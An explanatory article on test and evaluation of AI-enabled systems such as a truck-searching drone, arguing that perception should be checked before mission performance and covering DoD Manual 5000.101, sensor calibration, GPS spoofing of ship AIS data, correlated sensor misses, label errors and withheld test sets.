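# Testing whether an AI-enabled system perceives its environment correctly before judging its mission performance

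## What must be shown, and why perception is checked first

An AI-enabled system is a machine, program or tool that uses artificial intelligence for at least part of its work. Many of these systems act in the physical world, including self-driving cars, automatic landing systems and military drones. They turn signals into a picture of their surroundings, use that picture to choose an action, and carry the action out. Test and evaluation determines how well a system does this and under what conditions it fails. The obvious method is to give the system its job and count the successes. Many test engineers also check the picture early on, because a system can complete its job while it is wrong about what is in front of it.

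For example, a user may want a small drone with a camera to search a valley for a certain type of truck and radio back its position. This is the mission task. The drone's perception pipeline turns raw signals into a description of the surroundings, in this case a list of objects with positions. It consists of the camera, the software that cleans up its images, and a trained detector that marks trucks in them. The drone also receives data feeds, which are information from sources other than its own sensors, such as a map and a position for the truck that another aircraft reported an hour ago. The decision logic, which is partly learned and partly programmed, then chooses an action based on what the drone has perceived. It may send the drone closer, continue the search, or transmit a report.

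To judge any of this, testers need ground truth, an independent record of what was really there, such as the log from a satellite-navigation receiver on the truck. They must also state the operating conditions, the places, weather, targets, sensors and opponents for which the user wants the system to work, because a detector that finds trucks on dry farmland at noon may miss them on snow at dusk. Testers commonly measure a detector's precision, the share of reported trucks that are real, and its recall, the share of real trucks that it reports.

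### The requirement in Manual 5000.101

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) makes testing the three steps a formal requirement. It covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do the mission with the system in realistic conditions, and it follows developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix faults. Live fire testing deals with survivability and lethality. Paragraph 4.3.b(4) requires test organisations to collect data to determine whether the system can use "sensors or data feeds to perceive its environment", process the associated logic, and engage in mission-relevant tasks.

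The paragraph lists the three without setting an order, a metric or a pass mark. Because it treats them as parts of a single "capability", a program office could argue that a good mission score covers all three. Elsewhere, the manual requires a program's test strategy to include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. It also requires testers to evaluate each AI model (the trained component, such as the drone's detector) together with the rest of the system. But testing the model as a standalone component appears only in a list of things that model testing "may include". The manual therefore permits checking perception first but does not require it, so the case for doing so has to come from engineering.

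The manual covers less than its title suggests. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, because the department considers test procedures most mature there. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, or to "other advanced types of AI". The manual therefore covers the drone's truck detector, but it would not cover a flight policy learned by trial and reward or a language model that wrote the drone's reports. Since designers often use reinforcement learning to train a system's choices, the exclusion probably affects the decision step more than perception. The manual gives no rule for a drone that combines covered and excluded components.

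The department, now called the Department of War, promised to update the manual once procedures for the excluded types matured. It had not done so by July 2026, when its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no change number. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* gives the same date for the parent instruction, 5000.98, and the log's later entries, through April 2026, concern other documents.

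Whether a given program must follow the manual is less certain. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe a Barrier Removal Board that the Pentagon created in its January 2026 AI strategy. The board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, including testing requirements. The manual is department policy, not statute, so the board may well be able to waive its requirements.

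### How a good score can hide bad perception

Suppose testers fly the drone 100 times and count a flight as a success if it reports a position within 50 metres of the truck. When the perception pipeline finds no truck, the decision logic reports a default position, the road junction in the middle of the search area. The test crew often parks the truck near that junction, so a flight can count as a success even when the drone never detected the truck.

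| | Mission succeeds | Mission fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Perception wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The bottom row is all that a mission score contains. The drone scores 83, and nothing in that number betrays that it missed the truck in 30 flights and was lucky in 20 of those. Written out, the score is a weighted average:

P(success) = P(right) × P(success | right) + P(wrong) × P(success | wrong) = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.83

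The last factor, 0.67, belongs to the test range and not to the drone. Now send the drone to a valley where drivers hide their trucks under trees, far from any junction. The factor drops to zero and the score drops to 63, even if the drone perceives exactly as well as before. (It would probably perceive worse under trees, so 63 is a generous estimate.)

More flights at the same range would not have helped with the junction problem, because the vehicles would have been parked in the same convenient places every time. With 100 flights, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 83 runs from about 74 to 89. Ten thousand flights would only narrow that interval to a width of less than two points.

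The score is also a poor guide to what engineers should repair. A second drone might perceive correctly in 90 of 100 flights, succeed in 75 of those, and succeed by luck in 8 of the other 10, which also gives it a score of 83. If its perception were made perfect and it acted on correct perceptions as well as before, it would succeed in 75 of every 90 flights, which is still about 83%. The same repair would raise the original drone's score to 90. The original drone's engineers should therefore work on the detector, and the second drone's engineers on whatever follows it. They can only find this out by recording what the drone perceived on each flight and comparing it with the ground truth.

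The argument for checking perception before the mission, and not just alongside it, is largely about cost. The Department of Defense makes it in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advice to test teams, not a directive. The guidebook covers systems that act physically and independently, whether they use machine learning or complex programmed rules. It estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, opponents and friendly forces combine into billions or trillions of possible situations, and no team can fly a meaningful share of them. It therefore recommends starting with isolated components, such as a target detector and the camera that feeds it. Testers can run this pair through large batches of cheap trials. Further tests would reveal little about conditions in which the detector always fails or easily succeeds, so the team saves its expensive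 flights for the conditions in between. The team then tests assemblies, such as all the modules that produce the platform's awareness of its situation, and finally the complete platform.

The guidebook also warns that delay, noise, miscalibration or failure in one component can escalate through the rest of the process. A team that discovers a blurred lens after a month of flights has to work out which of its conclusions about the decision logic still hold.

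Still, not every perception error is important. A detector that overlooks parked cars can search for trucks just as well, and a team could spend months perfecting perceptual detail that the mission does not need. One question in the guidebook is therefore how necessary or sufficient the sensors are for the decisions that mission success depends on. Testers should score perception on the objects and distances that matter to the task.

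### Parts that pass alone and fail together

The same Department of Defense guidebook contains the main objection to testing in stages. It lists "integrated system failures and deficiencies despite 'fully functioning' components" among the risks for autonomous systems, and warns that subsystems that seem to perform well separately can become ineffective or inconsistent when combined. For instance, an acoustic communications array may interfere with a sonar sensor on the same vehicle, or a navigation algorithm may depend on assumptions about how complex a scene the perception algorithm can handle.

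With the drone, the fault could be a delay. Suppose the detector finds 95% of trucks in recorded images, in a test that doesn't measure time, but needs three seconds per image on the drone's small computer. The software that converts a detection into a map position is accurate to 5 metres when testers feed it detections instantly. Both components pass, but in flight the software combines each detection with the drone's position at the moment the detection arrives. At 20 metres per second, the drone has moved 60 metres by then, so every report made on the move misses the 50-metre limit. A team that had only bench results would have approved a drone that cannot do its job. According to the guidebook, testers overestimate a system when they give its components ideal inputs without the noise and latency of real hardware.

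The guidebook describes a real case involving an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but before the flight test, a team of experts examined how the aircraft, its software and its human operators would interact. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handoffs between the human and the autonomy, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The case shows that standard checks can miss many hazards in these interactions, but because the team found them on paper, it does not show how many would have caused trouble in the air. The guidebook also acknowledges that the quality of such an analysis depends heavily on who performs it.

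So the objection defeats any plan that stops at component tests, but a plan can still begin with them. If the drone's reported locations are 60 metres off and the team already knows that the detector and the position software each work, it can go straight to the connection between them. Without the bench results, it would have to investigate the detector and the position software too. The department takes much the same position. It says that no single method produces enough evidence, and that even integration testing is "necessary but not sufficient" because some behaviour emerges only in complex, real environments.

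It also explains how to use a mismatch between the two kinds of test. When accurate, expensive tests of the system contradict the large, cheap batches of tests, the cause is usually a wrong assumption or a faulty model in the batches. Testers find and fix the flaw, rerun the batches, and only then widen the scope of the tests. Component results therefore remain predictions until a test of the whole system confirms them.

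### Which evidence bears on which stage

The Department of Defense guidebook divides testing into the four stages of the OODA loop, a model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide and act. According to the guidebook, each stage needs its own testing because the system is effective only if all of them work. The table applies the stages to the drone and adds the kinds of evidence that suit each.

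| Stage | In the drone | What testers examine | Evidence that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Camera and radio turn light and messages into digital data | Noise, resolution, calibration, effects of weather, failure modes | Measurements of sensors and data feeds |
| Orient | Software recognises the truck and combines it with the map and the older report | Match with ground truth, sensitivity to initial settings | Scores on labelled data, experiments that alter the input |
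| Decide | Logic chooses to approach, search on or report | Conflicting behaviours, unusual conditions, limits of time and energy | Internal records, interventions, mathematical proofs |
| Act | Motors and radio carry out the choice | Environmental limits, stability of control, rates of failure | Simulation of the whole system, field trials |

Perception, as the manual uses the term, covers two of these rows. The camera can deliver a sharp image (observe) in which the detector misses the truck (orient), and sensor measurements will not reveal that failure. Under the guidebook, testers should also check whether observation without orientation leads to reflexive actions instead of decisions, and the junction default is one such action.

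Observing and acting involve the physical world, whereas orienting and deciding happen entirely in software. This largely determines what testers can do easily. They can run a detector or a decision algorithm on recorded or simulated data as many times as their computers allow. They can also give the decision logic the truck's true position instead of the perceived one to see whether it then chooses well. But testing a lens in fog or a motor in a crosswind requires physical measurements, or at least a simulation checked against them.

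However, the stages form a loop, which limits what any row can establish alone. The drone's decision about where to fly determines what its camera captures next. If it mistakes a shadow for the truck and turns towards it, it may never collect the images that would correct the mistake. Recorded images cannot reproduce this because they stay the same whatever the drone decides. Testers need a closed-loop test, in simulation or in the field, in which the system's actions change what it senses next.

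Evidence from actual use also spans the table's categories. A runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the system is in service, can raise an alarm when the perceived picture looks wrong. Accident investigators work backwards from the outcome to the stage that went wrong, so they need the machine to have recorded what it perceived.

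## Measurements of the sensors and data feeds

Testers check the input before they score any model. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists the sensor properties to check but gives no procedures or pass marks. Teams therefore use procedures from ordinary measurement practice and set pass marks based on what the mission needs.

### Noise, bias, resolution and calibration

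Noise is the random scatter in a sensor's readings when nothing in the scene changes. To measure it, testers fix the sensor in front of a still target, record several hundred readings and calculate their standard deviation. Bias is a constant error, which testers find by comparing the average reading with that of a more accurate instrument. Suppose a surveyor measures the distance to a wall as 100.0 m, and a laser rangefinder's readings average 100.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Averaging 100 readings reduces the random error to 0.03 m, but the bias of 0.8 m remains.

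Resolution is the finest detail that a sensor can separate. To measure it, testers photograph a chart of increasingly fine lines with a camera, or move two reflectors closer together until a radar shows them as one. Resolution limits the range at which the drone can detect objects. If its camera spreads 4,000 pixels over a 60-degree view, it has about 67 pixels per degree. A truck 6 m long, side-on at 2 km, fills 0.17 degrees, or about 11 pixels. A detector that needs 20 pixels will not find that truck until the drone is within about 1.15 km, however well it scores on closer images.

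Calibration makes a sensor's readings match physical quantities and line up with the readings of other sensors. To calibrate a camera, testers photograph a checkerboard of known size from many angles. Software estimates the lens's focal length and distortion, then predicts where each corner should appear in further photographs. The calibration error is the distance in pixels between the predicted and actual corners.

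A sensor's good test result may not last. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that calibration drifts, biases grow and devices sometimes drop out. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), reviews faults in cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and cites studies of calibration drift caused by temperature in both radar and lidar. A careful team therefore repeats its measurements in heat and cold, after vibration, and both before the first flight and after the last.

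Possenti and colleagues sort faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They find that public datasets for difficult driving conditions concentrate on weather and leave the other origins largely underrepresented. A team that takes its test conditions from these datasets will test rain and snow but may never test a fading laser or a firmware error. The origin also determines the remedy. Engineers can replace a cracked lens, but fog degrades images even when the camera works as designed, so the team has to add another sensor or exclude fog from the stated operating conditions.

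### Alignment and time

Two well-calibrated sensors can still disagree about where an object is, because one of them points in a slightly different direction from what the software assumes. Testers place a target that both can detect, such as a metal reflector on a painted board, at a surveyed position and compare the results. An error of 0.5 degrees shifts an object at 200 m by

200 m × tan(0.5°) ≈ 1.7 m

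which is roughly the width of a car. The software could then attach the radar's speed reading to the wrong vehicle. At 20 m the same error is only 17 cm, and a team that tests in a hangar could easily overlook it. Testers therefore use targets at different distances. An error in angle grows with distance, whereas a sensor that sits 17 cm to the left of its assumed position produces a 17 cm shift everywhere.

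Errors in time become errors in position, as with the drone's slow detector. If a target flies at 250 m/s and its position reaches the software 0.2 s late, the software puts it

250 m/s × 0.2 s = 50 m

behind its true position. That alone would use up the 50 m that the drone's testers allowed for a successful report. The delay does less harm if the sensor stamps each measurement at the moment of capture, since the software can then work out how old it is and move the target forward along its course. If the software stamps the data on arrival, nothing in the record betrays the delay.

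To measure the delay, testers create an event at a known time, for example by using a precise clock to switch on a lamp in front of the camera. They compare that time with the time stamp on the first image that shows the light, and with the time the image reaches the model. They need to repeat the test many times with the onboard computer under full load, because the delay may vary. If it ranges from 0.15 to 0.25 s, correcting for an average of 0.2 s still leaves an error of up to 12.5 m at 250 m/s.

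In a single recording, delay and misalignment can cause the same offset. Testers separate them by changing the speed of the platform or the target. When both stand still, delay has no effect, so any remaining offset comes from alignment or calibration.

### Checks on data feeds

Testers check a data feed by comparing its records with things they already know. They can send the coordinates of a surveyed landmark through the feed and see where the system places it. This exposes mistakes in units and coordinate systems. A latitude of 34 degrees 30 minutes equals 34.5 degrees, so software that reads it as 34.30 moves the landmark by about 22 km. Several landmarks are better than one, because the faulty software would read a latitude of exactly 34 degrees 0 minutes correctly.

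The Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to avoid collisions, offers recent examples of most other faults. Each ship broadcasts its name, course, speed and position. As Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, the position comes from GPS, so if one ship receives a false GPS signal, a false position appears on other ships' screens.

Many AIS records are missing. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports that Pole Star, a ship-tracking company, analysed 102,075 vessels and counted 266,119 gaps in transmission between January and May 2026. Of these gaps, 33,045 lasted more than a week. Pole Star sells tracking data and benefits if gaps seem common, so its figures are more useful for choosing which faults to test for than for estimating exactly how often they occur.

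A gap in a ship's transmissions also has more than one possible cause. Blueconomy's *Navi fantasma e segnali falsi* describes a Greek shipowner who had at least five tankers switch off their transmitters in March 2026 to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iranian threats had almost closed. A system that deletes every ship that stops transmitting would have shown open water where those tankers were sailing. Testers should check that the system keeps such a ship in its picture and increases the uncertainty about its position over time.

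A feed can also contain duplicate records that put one ship in two places at once. Blueconomy, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the Russian tanker Pirop apparently broadcast two positions about 800 km apart at the same time on 27 August. Software that keeps only the latest record for each ship would show the tanker jumping back and forth. Searching for the same identity in two places catches this, but doesn't show which position, if either, is right.

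Testers must also determine how old each record is. At 40 km/h, the drone's truck could have driven 40 km in the hour since the other aircraft reported it. The record must therefore include the time of observation, not just the time of transmission. This matters most when the record describes a target for a weapon.

### False positions

Jamming overwhelms satellite signals with noise, so a receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver reports a false position while appearing to work normally. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites an estimate by the shipping intelligence firm Windward that such interference affected more than 1,100 commercial ships around the Gulf on 28 February 2026. Navigation systems showed ships at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence,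 logged 655 affected vessels from the start of the war to 3 March, so the two firms evidently count differently.

Comparing reported positions with a map can catch a ship falsely placed at an airport, but not one falsely placed on open water, so testers need to know whether the system also checks for impossible movement. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an hour of interference near Los Angeles on 29 January 2026. The AIS record of a large container ship briefly showed more than 100 knots, which no such ship can reach. A tanker's record showed a false speed of just over 30 knots, which a single limit of 40 knots for all ships would have missed. Aircraft reported similar problems, and government reference stations on land recorded abnormal signals, which confirmed that the fault lay outside the ships. The likely cause was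 a GPS test, so a system can receive false positions even far from any war.

A smooth false track is harder to detect. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that in March 2026 ships near the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts at MarineTraffic, a tracking platform, found that the tracks did not match the headings the ships reported. A ship's heading normally comes from its compass, which a false satellite signal does not affect. But anyone who forges the whole AIS message can invent a matching heading, and then only an outside source such as radar or a camera can expose the track.

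Digital signatures solve only part of this problem. They can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but a ship with a spoofed receiver would still send a validly signed message giving a false position.

Interference is now common enough to count as a normal operating condition for any system that relies on satellite navigation. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026) cites Windward's count of 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Interference can also do serious damage. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* links false positions to the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia in May 2025.

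Where a feed covers the same area as the system's own sensors, testers can compare the two. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) does this for a car that receives lists of objects from a roadside unit. The unit's estimated reliability stays high while its list matches the car's, drops sharply when the car detects a bicycle missing from the unit's list, and then slowly recovers. The method treats the car's perception as correct, so the estimate would also have dropped if the car had mistaken a shadow for a bicycle. It also cannot check objects that only the roadside unit can detect, which are the main reason for having the feed.

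*Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) looks for contradictions in the perception data that several vehicles share. It estimates reliability separately for each part of a scene, since the quality of the shared data can vary from one part to another.

### The hand-over to the model

Software usually changes the sensor's data before it reaches the model. It may shrink the image, reorder its colour channels and rescale its brightness to the range used in training. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small input changes as one reason comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. So testers should save the exact numbers that reach the model on the drone and compare them with the numbers the training software produces from the same image. They should match except for rounding.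 A common mistake is to swap the red and blue channels, which the crew may never notice because their screen shows the image before the swap.

Resizing an image can discard detail that the camera captured. If the software shrinks the drone's image from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, the truck at 2 km goes from 11 pixels to about 3. The detector needs 20 pixels, so it finds trucks only within about 290 m, even though the camera passed its test.

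Engineers may also compress the model to fit on the onboard computer, for example by storing its parameters as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to consider the effects of such compression, or of converting a model from one platform to another. Testers can check for these effects directly by running the same images through the original and compressed models and comparing individual detections. If the compressed model misses 40 distant trucks that the original detected, but detects 40 near ones that the original missed, overall recall stays the same even though the drone has become worse at searching a valley.

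The manual also says that the independent test data, which developers never get, should allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. A blank frame or a corrupted record therefore belongs in the test data. (Experiments that degrade the input step by step go further, since they measure how quickly the model's performance falls.)

### Comparing sensors without ground truth

Outside the laboratory, testers often have no ground truth. They can still compare sensors that measure the same thing, and with three sensors they can even estimate the noise of each. Suppose an aircraft has altimeters A, B and C with independent errors. The variance of the difference between two altimeters, which is the square of its standard deviation, equals the sum of their own variances. It follows that

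Var(A) = ½ × [Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C)]

If the three variances on the right are 25, 13 and 20 square metres, A has a variance of 9 square metres and therefore a noise of 3 m. The same calculation gives 4 m for B and 2 m for C, without needing the true height. But if all three altimeters convert air pressure into height with the same wrong setting, they are wrong by the same amount, and the differences between them do not change.

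Comparisons between detections have the same limitation. *Failing to Learn* (2017) looks for objects that a self-driving car's detector missed by comparing what it detected in the two images from a stereo camera. An object detected in only one image was probably missed in the other, and testers can find these misses without labelling the images by hand. The method can't find objects that the detector missed in both images.

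This also weakens pass marks based on agreement between sensors. One test case in *System robustness against single sensor failure*, from the European research project VALU3S, requires radar detections to match 99% of those from a traffic camera. If the camera detects 900 of 1,000 passing vehicles, the radar could pass by matching 891 of those detections, even if it missed the other 109 vehicles.

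### Sensors that fail together

Designers often fit different sensors in the hope that one will detect what another misses. If each of two sensors misses 1 object in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same object once in a million. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give an approximation for misses that are not independent:

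P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is the miss rate of each sensor and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, which is roughly what happens when a tenth of the misses share a cause, the probability that both sensors miss is 0.0001 + 0.000001, or about 1 in 10,000. Adding the second sensor therefore reduces misses about tenfold, compared with a thousandfold if the misses were independent.

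Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving the correlation between sensors' misses is negligible takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. To show with 95% confidence that joint misses are rarer than one in a million, a team needs about 3 million test objects without a joint miss. If the team may assume that the sensors miss objects independently, it needs only about 3,700 objects per sensor without a miss. But by their formula, showing that the correlation is low enough to justify that assumption takes about 2.7 million objects.

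They also measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of neural networks. On handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks trained on the same data and about 0.58 when they trained on separate data. Changing the design of one network made almost no difference. To imitate different sensors, they gave the networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, which lowered the correlation further but not enough to achieve the saving. They call the results preliminary and do not apply them directly to real cameras, lidar and radar.

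In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving sensor data, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last column of the table multiplies the two miss rates to give the share of objects both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

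| Distance | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss, measured | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Distant objects are hard for both detectors, which explains some of the gap in the bottom row. But joint misses also exceed the prediction within every distance band, and within 10 m they are nearly 1.8 times as common as they would be if the detectors missed objects independently.

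The figures describe each sensor together with its detector, so they do not isolate hardware failures. An object also counts as missed if the detector placed it too inaccurately, which helps to explain the high rates. Because misses are so common, the study cannot show how strongly two sensors' misses would be correlated if each missed only 1 object in 1,000. It does show that testers should not multiply miss rates without evidence that the misses are independent.

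It is safer to look for causes that can make several sensors miss the same object, and to measure these joint misses where those causes are present. Fog can affect a camera and a lidar at once, and two sensors may share a power supply, a clock or a mounting bracket. If the shared clock is wrong, the sensors will agree with each other but not with the map. Testers should record each sensor's output before fusion, the step that combines several sensors into one picture, because fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, as Possenti and colleagues point out. To show that joint misses are rarer than 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 objects without a joint miss, provided that the test objects represent the conditions of use. Berk (2017) also accounts for dependent errors when estimating how much test driving a multi-sensor car needs.

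A perception model can make errors even when its sensor data are good. Cao and colleagues ran two detectors, and at least one of them missed about 11% of the cars that were within 30 m and returned at least 50 lidar points. Another vehicle may have blocked the camera's view of some of the missed cars, but any that the lidar detector missed had still returned plenty of points. Testers can find such failures only by comparing the model's output with ground truth.

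## Scores on labelled data

Testers score a perception model by running it on recorded images or other sensor data for which they have the right answers, called labels. For the drone's detector, each label is a box around a truck. The detector draws its own boxes and gives each one a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability that the box contains a truck. A program pairs the detector's boxes with the labelled ones and counts the matches.

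### When a box counts as correct

A detected box almost never coincides exactly with the labelled one, so testers need a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is box overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a label is 40 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 20 = 600 pixels, so

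overlap = 600 / (800 + 800 − 600) = 0.6

Many tests accept a detection if the overlap is at least 0.5. A box 15 pixels off would have an overlap of 500/1,100 = 0.45, so the detection would count as two errors, a false report and a missed truck. The rule is stricter for small objects. On a truck that appears ten times larger, an error of 10 pixels still leaves an overlap of 0.95.

If a 6-metre truck fills 40 pixels, the rejected box would misplace it by only about 2.3 m. The drone has to report positions to within 50 m, so the rule would reject a detection that is good enough for the mission. Testers can instead set the limit in metres. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) does this for a car's stop-sign detector, which must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position. A larger error could make the car respond to a sign meant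 for another road. Testers can't check this from box overlap alone, because a box can fit a sign perfectly in the image while the software gets the sign's distance wrong.

### Precision, recall and confidence on six detections

Suppose a small test set contains five labelled trucks and the detector draws six boxes. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident and shows what precision and recall would be if the detector had stopped after each row.

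| Confidence | Matches a truck? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.85 | No | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.60 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The detector never found the fifth truck. Each truck can match only one box, so a second box on the same truck would count as a false report.

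In flight, the drone ignores boxes below a confidence threshold that the engineers choose. With a threshold of 0.8, it would report three boxes, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, it would report five boxes, and precision and recall would both be 0.60. Lowering the threshold usually finds more trucks but also produces more false reports.

Average precision combines all thresholds into one number. To calculate it, testers take the precision at each row that matches a truck, add these values, and divide by the number of labelled trucks:

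average precision = (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 5 = 0.68

The missed truck adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. Public benchmarks smooth the precision values first, which would barely change this result. Average precision is useful for comparing detectors, but the drone uses one threshold in flight, so testers also need the precision and recall at that threshold.

Confidence calibration is the match between the detector's confidence scores and how often it is right. Testers sort the boxes into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct boxes. The three most confident boxes here average 0.90, but only two are right, so the detector is overconfident by 0.23 in that group. The other three average 0.57 and two are right, so it is underconfident by 0.10. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted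 by the number of boxes in each group, or about 0.17. Comparing all six boxes at once would give a gap of only 0.07, because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. A real test needs far more boxes in each group, since one different result here would change a group's share of correct boxes by 33 percentage points.

A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. Halving every confidence value would change the calibration but not the average precision, because the boxes would stay in the same order. Calibration does not reflect the missed fifth truck, because the detector drew no box there. Testers still need to simulate the whole system or fly it to learn whether any of these scores predicts success at the task.

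### Who makes the labels, and how often they are wrong

People make most labels, either by drawing boxes on the images by hand or by correcting boxes that another model has proposed. A reviewer may check some of the boxes. In a field test, testers can also check them against the log from the truck's satellite-navigation receiver. The Department of Defense's manual requires a program's test strategy to include data cards, which explain how a dataset came about. It gives annotation methods as an example of what the cards contain, but sets no limit on the share of wrong labels.

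*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The estimate for the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is at least 6%. Software flagged labels that looked doubtful, and people then checked those examples. The figures are minimums because errors the software missed were not counted. They cover labels for whole examples, such as "dog" for a photograph, and don't measure how often annotators of aerial images misplace or forget a box.

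Wrong labels limit the score even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 objects as trucks, but 30 are rocks. A detector that finds every truck and ignores every rock gets a recall of 97%. If the annotators also overlooked 30 real trucks, the detector's correct boxes on those count as false reports and reduce its precision to 97%. A team that compares two detectors with scores of 96% and 97% on such data may be measuring mostly the annotators' mistakes.

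Label errors can also raise a score. Suppose the detector finds 900 of 1,000 correctly labelled trucks, but both the annotators and the detector miss another 100 trucks under trees. The measured recall is 90%, but the true recall is 900/1,100, or 82%. Such shared mistakes are more likely if annotators start from boxes that a similar detector proposed.

A common way to clean a test set is to re-examine the images where the detector and the labels disagree. This raises the score by correcting labels where the detector was right, but it does not find trucks missing from both the labels and the detector's output. Testers should therefore also re-examine a random sample of images where the detector and the labels agree, and preferably compare some of them with position records from the trucks.

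### Test data that developers never see

The manual describes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check its progress and choose settings | Yes |
| Test | Assess the finished model's capabilities and limits | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Evaluate performance in operational conditions | No |

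Developers can overfit to the shared test set without any intention to cheat. Suppose they train 20 versions of the detector, each with a true recall of 90%, and score them on the same 100 trucks. Chance alone shifts each score by about 3 points, so if the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score around 95% or 96%. The developers naturally choose that version and report its score. On new data, its recall would fall back to about 90%. (Real versions share many errors, which makes the effect smaller.)

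The same problem can affect published research. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026), which tests prediction models on simulated aircraft-engine data, acknowledges that earlier versions of the work had already been scored on the official test data. It therefore calls the later comparisons exploratory, and notes that its confidence intervals do not correct for choosing among models.

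To prevent this, the manual requires the operational test organisations and a "trusted agent" appointed by the program to withhold the independent set from developers. This works only while developers learn nothing from the set. If testers report each score and developers adjust the detector in response, the set gradually becomes another validation set. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which helps if testers add new images faster than developers learn about the old ones.

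The manual requires the independent set to have "no common instance" with the other three. A team could technically meet this requirement by putting one video frame in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the independent set. Testers can avoid this by assigning all the frames from a flight, or preferably from a valley, to the same set.

The independent set should contain both familiar and new conditions, and the mix affects the overall score. If a detector finds 95% of trucks in familiar conditions and 50% in new ones, its recall is 86% on a set that is four-fifths familiar and about 73% on a set that is half familiar. Testers should therefore report scores for familiar and new conditions separately.

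### What the aviation and road-vehicle documents ask

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act requires training, validation and test data for these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. EASA's slides on the proposal compare its existing objectives with the Act's duties, including a duty to examine data for biases that could affect health and safety.

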